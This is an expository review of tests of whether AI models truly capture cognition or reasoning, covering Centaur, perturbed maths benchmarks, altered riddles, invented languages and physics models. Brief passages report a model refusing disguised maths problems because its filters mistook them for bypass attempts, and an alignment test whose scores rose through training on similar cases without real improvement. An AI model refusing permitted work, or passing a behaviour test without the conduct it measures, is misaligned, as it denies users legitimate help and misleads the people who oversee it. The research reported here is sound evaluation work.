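Here k is the number of possible responses, so ln k is the score for guessing. If a model scores 0.50 on a task with two options, and 0.60 after the removal, R is (0.693 − 0.60)/(0.693 − 0.50), or about 0.48. The averages for eight models on 27 experiments were:

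| Text given to the model | Advantage remaining (R) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked as well | −0.12 |
| Only the choices | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, a short note on the possible responses replaced the instructions. Masking the content alone reduced R by 0.96, nearly the whole of the models' original advantage over guessing. This was 75.7% of the total loss from the first row to the last. Oh and Gobet describe it as destroying 75.7% of what the models had learned. That understates the effect, because the models ended up doing worse than guessing, so the total loss was larger than their original advantage.

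These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. In both studies, removing the instructions reduces performance only slightly, presumably because the rest of the transcript shows what the task is. Oh and Gobet also confirm that choices alone are enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, though they are not enough in most experiments.

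The test used smaller models trained in the same way as Centaur, not Centaur itself. The masked text was unlike anything in their training data, which may be partly why they did worse than guessing. A model trained from the start on choices alone might predict better, so the experiment shows what these models rely on but not how well a person's choices can be predicted from their past choices.

In another test, Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent, and shuffling them hardly changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, participants chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Shuffling these trials did change the predictions, as it should. Together with the masking results, this is good evidence against the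 idea that such models merely continue a pattern of key presses, but it doesn't show that they process the stimuli the way people do.

### Digit spans and reaction times

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had severely tested Centaur, for example by changing an experiment's conditions to see whether the model responds as people do. Bowers describes two such changes in a comment below *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*. Centaur could often repeat 256 digits correctly, while people can typically repeat about seven. In a reaction-time task, it could give an accurate response with a reaction time of 1 millisecond, or any other time the researchers asked for.

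How Centaur works explains both results. It can refer back to any part of a transcript of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so a list of 256 digits fits easily. It writes its reaction times as numbers in the text, and they are unrelated to how long it takes to compute an answer. Centaur has neither the limited store nor the fading memories that an ordinary model of short-term memory might include.

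Bowers and his colleagues submitted these results to *Nature*, which declined to publish them. According to Bowers, the editor replied that Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it is not a theory, and that it should not be expected to match people in extreme situations. Bowers answered that it is not extreme to expect a model of human short-term memory to have a limited short-term memory. The journal *eLife* objected that the criticism should not depend on one result that different training data might change. Bowers points out that the published model fails, though he accepts that another might pass.

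The editor's reply is reasonable if Centaur is just a tool for predicting behaviour in ordinary experiments. Most tools have a limited range, and few psychologists would ask anyone to remember 256 digits. But Binz and colleagues also suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before running them on people, and someone who used it to decide how many digits to include in a memory test could be badly misled. The memory limit also matters if the claim is that Centaur captures human cognition, because the limit is a central fact about human cognition.

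### Predicting a person and simulating one

A model can also predict each choice well and still behave unlike a person when it generates a whole session by itself. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which one of two options is rewarded more often until the better option switches without warning.

Suppose an experiment studies whether people switch options when the payoffs change, and a participant chooses the first option 50 times, then the second option 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. But when it simulates a participant, a change in payoffs doesn't make it switch.

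Binz and colleagues knew of this problem and ran simulations in which Centaur's own choices became part of the transcript. On the horizon task, which studies when people try an uncertain option to learn about it, Centaur averaged 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-step task, its simulated players varied in the same way as people. Some tended to repeat whatever had just brought treasure, some planned using their knowledge of where each spaceship usually goes, and others mixed the two.

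Namazova and colleagues got less favourable results:

| Task | Prediction | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching payoffs | Better than Llama | Weaker response to the switch than Llama, and none at all in some runs |
| Horizon task | Similar to a psychological model | No human-like effect of the number of choices left |
| Sorting cards by a rule that changes | Worse than a psychological model | Many more errors than people make |

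Centaur's training data included the first two kinds of task but not the card-sorting test. The data for the first task came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the detailed comparison there is with another simulation. But people and animals are known to change their choices within several trials of such a switch, so a simulated participant that never does is clearly unrealistic.

The two groups disagree about the horizon task, perhaps because they measured different things. In this task, people have either one or six free choices left, and they explore more when they have six because they can use what they learn in later choices. Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur made the best choice at each point, whereas Binz and colleagues compared average earnings and an estimate of exploration for the session. Behavior can differ over time even when these averages are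 similar. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, it seems unwise to use Centaur in place of participants, even for tasks it was trained on.

### Replications with other language models

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur's performance is not special. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether an AI system is a plausible model of human thought. They gave the two-step task to five general-purpose language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with 0.51 for Centaur and 0.61 for the psychological model in the *Nature* paper.

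These models had information that Centaur lacked. For each trial, they could look up a file that listed which aliens would hand over treasure. People tend to choose options that pay off, so knowing the outcome makes their choices easier to predict. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld the current trial's outcomes from two of the models, the scores worsened to 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 for guessing. The researchers also had to estimate these models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times, while Centaur's probabilities come directly from the model. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models can match Centaur.

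Their check of the psychological baseline is more useful. When the psychological model's parameters come from other participants in the magic-carpet study, its score improves from 0.61 to 0.588. This reduces Centaur's lead from 0.10 to about 0.08, so Centaur still leads on this task under the fairer comparison.

Da Pelo and colleagues also question the evidence from brain scans. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Not Even Wrong* that both Centaur and the brain simply reflect the structure of the task. In Marr's terms, the match would then be evidence about what people compute, not how they compute it.

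Da Pelo and colleagues asked three language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, after showing them an example. The answers had average correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 with the human pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the models may largely have copied the example, since some regions are always more active than others. The study's measure differs from the one in the *Nature* paper, so the numbers are not comparable, but the result does show that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to obtain.

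### Can a model that fits anything be a theory?

Orr and colleagues make the more basic objection that a theory of cognition has to exclude some kinds of behaviour. Soar and ACT-R rule out memories that become easier to recall as time passes, better recall of long lists than of short ones, and actions that become more frequent because they bring no reward. If people behaved in these ways, that would count against the theories. But if Psych-101 had contained such data, Centaur would have learned to predict them. Its success therefore doesn't explain why people have the memories and habits that they do.

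"Not Even Wrong" also argues that if Centaur had failed, we would have learned nothing about human cognition, because the fault might lie in the training data, the training method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters. This is why the paper takes its title from a phrase of the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

The method used to build Centaur could have fitted almost any regular behaviour, but the finished model has fixed parameters, so its predictions exclude some behaviour. When Binz and colleagues tested it on economic games, it predicted 64% of people's moves but only 35% of artificial players' moves. Its predictions for new experiments can also be wrong, and Bowers found some that are. The finished model's limits come from its data and not from an idea about the mind. A correct prediction is therefore evidence that the data contained a pattern that extends to the new case,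 but it doesn't identify the mechanism behind that pattern.

Orr and colleagues also apply a list of 12 criteria for theories of the mind that goes back to Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. They report that Centaur's developers claimed in supplementary material that it was the first model to satisfy most of them. Their own verdicts on the finished model are much less favourable:

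| Newell's criterion | Verdict of Orr and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Respond flexibly to almost any environment | No |
| Operate in real time | Unspecified |
| Behave rationally and adapt effectively | Unspecified |
| Use vast knowledge of the environment | Yes |
| Cope with errors and the unexpected | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | Maybe |
| Use natural language | Yes |
| Have a sense of self | No |
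| Learn from the environment | Not in the usual sense |
| Acquire abilities through development | Unknown |
| Arise through evolution | Unknown |
| Be realisable in the brain | No |

Several of these verdicts depend on counting only changes to Centaur's parameters as learning. The parameters stay fixed after training, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives. But Centaur's predictions do change during a session as feedback appears in the transcript, and the masking experiment suggests that models of this kind depend on the content of that feedback. This seems to count at least partly as learning from the environment. The verdict on real time is harder to dispute, because Centaur doesn't specify how long a mental step takes.

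They also argue that Centaur's version of the experiments differs from the one people take. In a test of self-control, for instance, people watch colours appear on a screen and must press a key for one colour but not the other, while Centaur receives a written account of the same events. Nobody has given people the written version, so we don't know whether they would respond the same way or use the same mental processes.

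Centaur's developers can answer the objection that a theory must exclude more than Centaur does by replying that they don't offer it as a theory. The *Nature* paper ends by leaving the translation of Centaur into a unified theory to future research. According to Orr and colleagues, an earlier version made the stronger claim that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition. It is still an open question whether Centaur can help anyone find a unified theory, and Bowers and colleagues doubt that it would offer much insight even if it behaved exactly like a person.

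### Noise ceilings

One way in which a good predictor can help is by showing how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all. Suppose people choose option A 70% of the time and option B 30% of the time, and nothing indicates which they will choose next. The best possible model gives these probabilities every time, and its average score is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.611

This limit is called the noise ceiling, although for NLL it is the lowest achievable score. A theory that scores 0.65 achieves about half of the possible improvement over guessing, even though guessing scores 0.693. No theory could improve on 0.65 by more than 0.04.

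Nobody knows the limit in a real experiment, so Oh and Gobet propose estimating it with models trained on Psych-101. They describe similar earlier work by Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained a network on 82.8 million moves in the game 4-in-a-row. Using the network, they found systematic failures in a psychological model of how people plan their moves, which they could not have detected from the raw data alone.

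People are at least as predictable as a network's score indicates, apart from chance variation in the test data, but a better network could always show that they are more predictable. The eight models score within a narrow range on familiar experiments, which suggests that they are close to the limit of predictability. However, they all learned from the same data by the same method, so they could all miss the same patterns. Oh and Gobet also warn that the estimates have not been validated for kinds of experiment absent from the training data, where larger models still do noticeably better.

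### Scientific regret minimisation

A noise ceiling shows that a theory is missing something, but not what. Researchers using scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed in 2020, look for individual choices that a network predicts well and the theory predicts badly. They then try to work out what these choices have in common and revise the theory. They usually need a very large dataset to train a network for the experiment in question, but Centaur could let them skip that training.

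Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts recommended them. The experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. The original study had considered three strategies:

- Add up the recommendations, with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.
- Count the recommendations equally.
- Follow the best expert who favours one product over the other.

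The researchers first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its suggestions was that people count the recommendations and follow the best expert only when there is a tie. This strategy fit the choices better than the three original strategies, with an Akaike information criterion (AIC) of 181.7 (lower is better), but Centaur's AIC was 72.5.

They then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur's advantage was greatest. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer recommendations, apparently because a better expert had recommended it. In one case, the first expert recommended only product A, the second and third recommended only product B, and the fourth recommended both. The participant chose A, but the counting rule predicts B because it has three recommendations to A's two.

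The researchers replaced the strict rule with a mixture of the two strategies. Following the best expert is equivalent to giving the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and counting gives each a weight of 1. A parameter σ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

weight = σ × (best-expert weight) + (1 − σ) × 1

In the example, A scores 2 − 0.875σ and B scores 3 − 2.125σ, so the model favours A when σ is above 0.8. The new model has only two adjustable parameters for each person, σ and one for how consistently the person chooses. Its AIC was 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

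The new model improves our understanding because it describes which information people use and how they combine it. Its formula adds up weighted recommendations, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. If σ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Binz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted recommendations. The result is evidence against the particular weights in the original study, but it cannot show whether people mix two rules or use one rule with different weights, because both descriptions predict the same choices.

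The researchers also appear to have used the same participants' choices to develop the new model and to calculate its AIC. If so, the model matches those choices partly because it was developed to fit them, and a test on new participants would be more convincing. To find out whether people combine two rules, psychologists would need other evidence, such as the order in which people look at the recommendations or how long they take to decide.

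## Changing the test while keeping the required ability the same

Oskar Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by removing the questioner's cues while keeping the arithmetic the same. Researchers can test AI systems in a similar way. They can change a detail that doesn't affect the right answer and check whether the system's answer stays the same, or change a detail that does affect it and check whether the system's answer changes as it should.

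Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. He then has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Three pupils get this right. Asha works out what the words mean. Ben adds up the daily amounts but subtracts any other number in the problem. Cara has memorised the answer and recognises the problem even when some of the words change.

| Version | Asha | Ben | Cara |
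|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Plums instead of kiwis | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small | 190 | 185 | 190 |
| Oliver eats five of Sunday's kiwis | 185 | 185 | 190 |

Ben fails only the version with the small kiwis, and Cara fails only the one with the eaten kiwis, so researchers need both kinds of change. Liu and Ding made a change that should affect the answers when they replaced Centaur's instructions with an order to always choose J.

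A wrong answer to an altered question is evidence of a shortcut only if the question still requires the same ability and is about as difficult as before. This has often been hard to ensure.

### School maths with new names and numbers

The small kiwis come from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with an irrelevant clause, like the one about small kiwis. These are the percentages that some of their 25 models got right:

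| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models could not do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. New names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o and o1-mini, so the main evidence for this claim about the stronger models is in the last column. On the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185, as Ben did.

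Some of the irrelevant clauses are easy to misread as relevant. In one problem, a café sells sourdough loaves for $9 and muffins for $3. Someone buys ten of each, plans to donate three loaves and two muffins, and wants to know how much more the loaves cost than the muffins. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person who assumes every detail matters might do the same.

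Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models on questions with new names and numbers. Using a statistical model that accounts for differences in question difficulty, they found a significant change in only eight. The main problem is that the original score is based on only 100 questions. Phi-3-mini's score of 85% could have a standard error of up to 3.6 points, so a fall of 4.3 points may be due to chance.

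The altered questions also contained larger numbers. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Another small model, Phi-2, did worse on the new versions when it did the arithmetic itself, but not when it wrote a program to do it. Apparently, it could still work out how to solve the problems but had trouble calculating with larger numbers. For two other models, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training.

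A change that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In the original study, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, which would be surprising if the changes had no effect. But the models all answered the same questions, so larger numbers in the new versions could have lowered most of their scores together. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under a different set of statistical assumptions, though they doubt that more statistical testing would add much.

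### Changing the method of solution

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. In the simple version, the answer is different but the original method still works. In the hard version, an equally small change to the wording makes the original method fail.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
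| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

MetaMath-13B seems to have memorised many solutions. It solved 32% of the original problems from the benchmark's public training set, but only 5% of those from its test set. When Huang and colleagues made simple changes to the training problems, its score on them fell to 7%. o1-mini, by contrast, had no trouble with simple changes.

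The drops in the last column are harder to interpret, because the hard versions require more advanced mathematics as well as a different method. The researchers therefore looked at the mistakes. In one original problem, three of the ten people sitting around a table are chosen at random to give presentations. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the order of presenting matters, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways to choose three presenters in order. The second can sit in any of the ten seats, with the first on either side and the third on the other, so 20 of the 720 choices work and the probability is 1/36.

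Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. After inspecting 20 errors on different problems, Huang and colleagues estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. These percentages are rough, but they suggest that the fall in accuracy came partly from misapplied methods and partly from harder mathematics.

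Another approach is to keep the mathematics the same and change only how the problem is written. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. For example, they reversed the order of the words or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. In nearly every case, they told the models how to recover the original. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for two of the smaller open models.

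The smaller models may have failed to decode the text, in which case the result is weak evidence about their mathematical ability. Claude 4.6 Opus also lost 52%, but mainly because it refused many of the disguised prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to bypass its safeguards.

Typing errors had a larger effect on GPT-5.4. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy in thinking mode fell by an average of 14.7 percentage points when prompts contained typing errors, the largest fall among the leading systems tested. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same with and without thinking mode, so the extra reasoning seems to have made it more sensitive to these errors. The two studies' results may differ because a reader can recover disguised text exactly, whereas a typing error can destroy information.

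### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the day he leaves to Monday, so that no trick is needed. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles, tested nine language models ten times on each item, and gave each of 100 adults six items.

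| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Memorisation explains the models' lower scores on the altered riddles better than difficulty does, because people found the altered versions easier. To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and checked whether it could continue the text almost word for word. Models tended to do better on riddles they had memorised but worse on the altered versions of those riddles. In 90.8% of their mistakes on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't one.

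People also got about a fifth of the altered riddles wrong, so a few mistakes on such items don't prove that someone is unable to reason. The models differed from people in how much worse they did without the trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest overall accuracy at 91%, usually recognised when a literal answer was enough, but the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles.

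None of the models used extended reasoning in this study. Extended reasoning might have helped, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that o3 and Qwen3-32B, which do reason at length, could still fall back on familiar solutions to problems that had changed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same failure on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles.

A model might also treat the change as a typing error and answer what appears to be the intended question. Outside an experiment, this would often be helpful. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) raises this possibility and reports that scores fell by over 50% on average after subtle changes to simple problems. It also tested a prompt stating that the question was correct and that the model should answer it exactly as written. This is a sensible control for any test that alters a famous problem.

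### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers can also keep the concept the same and change what the system has to do with it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues compared how well models define a concept with how well they use it. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When they asked it about the result, it correctly answered that the words didn't rhyme.

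Their theory starts from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and also write bad haikus, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation f labels each possible definition or example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a minimal set for which:

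f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies f = f\*, for every interpretation f that people have

A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in S correctly but its interpretation is wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, impressive façades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that human tests are valid for language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. By their definition of a valid test, this condition is stricter than necessary. A model could have misunderstandings that no person has, and the test would still be valid as long as each one led to a wrong answer to at least one question in S. Two-digit multiplication problems don't meet this weaker condition, because the pupil with the memorised table answers them all correctly without knowing how to multiply.

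"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, produce an example, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. The average "potemkin rates", which measure failure on these tasks after a correct definition, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is the error rate doubled, so that guessing would score 1, and 0.55 therefore means that models misclassified about 27.5% of examples.

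Models are much better at defining concepts than at using them, but it is less clear that people are different. A student can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) and still fail to find one in a game. Mancoridis and colleagues address this by also requiring a model to answer some classification questions correctly before crediting it with the keystone. This stricter requirement improved later performance only modestly. They answer the objection that people might fail the tasks too by giving examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people who had passed the same keystone would be stronger evidence.

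They also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini did so only about 1.5% of the time. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong by the models' own standards about 31% of the time overall, and 33% of the time for o3-mini. The researchers treat every such disagreement as a misunderstanding, but some could be slips by a model that has the concept, since people don't always agree with their own earlier marking either.

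### Invented languages

If language models could only reproduce familiar sequences of words, they should be unable to follow rules that require unfamiliar sequences. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) with invented languages that they described in English without examples. They ran four models, one of them both with and without its thinking mode, 50 times on each task.

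In one experiment, the researchers listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. They told the models either to write a story in a language made of these pairs or to ignore the pairs and write in English. A third prompt simply requested an English story. The median shares of letter pairs in the output that came from the list were:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | List given, story in English | Story in the invented language |
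|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

Including the letters in the prompt had a small effect, but instructing the models to use them had a very large one. A fourth model, Llama, did not reliably distinguish the two instructions. It was the only model that had no further training after it learned to predict text.

In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb. When told that the extra verb should be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less closely related verbs, even though related verbs are more likely to appear together in ordinary text.

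Translation was a stricter test because it had an answer key. The first invented language marks the past tense with -qw, the present with -jx and the future with -kz. The second uses -jx for the past, -kz for the present and -qw for the future. To translate "she walked" correctly, a model has to change -qw to -jx, because copying -qw would turn the sentence into "she will walk". All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen with thinking sometimes matched it exactly.

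A harder translation task used text in which digits and punctuation replaced the letters, so it shared no characters with the correct answer. The median similarity to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 for Qwen with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning but still depend strongly on familiar forms.

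This is good evidence against the strongest version of the "stochastic parrot" view, that models use only superficial statistical patterns. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But they counted any clear movement in the right direction as success, and they do not claim that the models understand language as people do. Their results are also compatible with the failures on riddles and definitions, because a model may be able to represent a rule and still follow a more familiar pattern when the two conflict.

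### Drug molecules in altered proteins

Sometimes a system's answer stays the same when it should change. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes a study in which language models predicted the outcomes of neuroscience experiments better than experts did. In a follow-up, models trained on articles with the characters in reverse order did slightly better still. This suggests that the models were not reading the articles as people do, but their predictions may still have had a sound basis, since reversed text contains the same information.

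With proteins, researchers can change the test by removing the physical reason for the original answer. Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's shape and the position of a small molecule, such as a drug, that binds to it. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested four of these programs on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids around the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. In another version, they used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should leave no room for ATP.

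The programs still tended to put ATP in its original position, in some cases with its atoms overlapping the protein's. They had probably learned that proteins like CDK2 hold ATP there, but not enough about why. These programs return a position for any molecule they receive, so placing ATP somewhere was not in itself a mistake. The expected result came from chemical principles rather than laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, but a prediction with overlapping atoms is wrong whatever those measurements would show.

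A program with this weakness can still be useful for proteins similar to those it learned from. It is less reliable for predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, because that depends on details the program seems not to use.

### Storms that a weather model has never seen

Weather models that learn from past data have done better on some physical tests. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2024) studied Pangu-Weather, a neural network that forecasts weather without solving the equations of physics. They started from average conditions, which never occur exactly in real weather, and added a disturbance. Steady heating in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. A disturbance in the jet stream over the North Pacific grew into realistic storms with fronts. When they changed only the pressure field,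 the winds adjusted to balance it within about six hours.

Hakim and Masanam also placed areas of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic in the model. These became hurricanes only if they were strong enough to begin with, and none developed when all the moisture was removed from the air. Removing moisture should matter, because hurricanes get their energy from water vapour. They concluded that the model had encoded realistic physics.

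Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, changed the training data instead. They trained versions of another network, FourCastNet, with and without tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, and tested them on category 5 storms. The versions forecast global weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms accurately. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin in the training data, the network had some success with category 5 storms there, so it could apply what it had learned from storms in other basins.

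The two studies used different networks, but their results are easy to reconcile. A network can learn how storms form and move, and apply that knowledge to a different ocean, without learning how strong storms can become. Its average accuracy would not show this, because very strong storms are such a small part of the world's weather.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compared hurricane forecasts from Google DeepMind's learned model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. This is strong evidence of practical skill, but only a storm more intense than those in the training data would test the weakness that Sun and colleagues found.

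### When a failure disappears

Many published failures concern models that developers have since replaced. Fodor cites a study that gave GPT-4 different versions of a false-belief task like the one about Sally's marble. GPT-4 got nearly every question right on some versions and none right on two others. Such results count against claims about GPT-4, but they cannot show that language models in general lack an ability. Disguising text had a small effect on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded with altered riddles, so such general claims call for caution.

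Once researchers publish altered questions, developers can train a model on them or on similar ones, so a failure can disappear without the model gaining the required ability. Cara could learn the answer to the problem about eaten kiwis and then get all four versions right, but she would still fail if Oliver ate six. To find out whether a newer model has the ability, researchers need new alterations that its developers did not prepare it for.

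*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to improve the conduct of older versions of its assistant, Claude. A test put the models in fictional dilemmas where they could misbehave. Training on cases like those in the test raised the score, but the models did no better on separate audits of their behaviour, so the higher score was poor evidence that their conduct had improved in general.

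Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why. A good score is more informative after this kind of training, because the training included no cases like those in the test from which the model could have learned its responses.

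## Models trained in worlds whose rules are known

Nobody knows the principles behind people's choices, so it is hard to tell whether Centaur has captured them. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by writing the rules of a small artificial world and training a network on data from it. They can then measure how accurately the network predicts, and separately check whether it has learned the rules.

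Planets suit such experiments because astronomers have predicted their motion in two very different ways. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which gave very precise predictions. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force between the Sun and the planet, and his laws apply to many problems besides orbits. A network that predicts orbits well might rely on something like Kepler's pattern, on Newton's law, or on neither.

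### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems left out of training, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

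According to Newton, the force between a planet and its star is:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the network had been using this law to predict orbits, it should have learned to output the force from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the true forces at 1% of the recorded points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

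The task was feasible, because a much simpler method predicted the forces well from the same number of examples. Vafa and colleagues call this method an oracle because it receives the true state of the system (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities) instead of a list of past positions. It predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar points in the training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems. They drew five samples of its new predictions and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that each sample implied:

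| Sample | Law implied by the network | Law implied by the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) | m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the network's five formulas do not even contain the distance.

The training data included two true forces from each test orbit. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so these two examples are enough to work out the other forces, even though the orbit itself reveals very little about the planet's mass, m₁, because a heavier planet would follow almost the same path.

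Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. This conclusion is less certain than their finding that the network does not follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same set of test orbits. If no simple formula fits the predictions, the search for one may just return a different bad formula each time.

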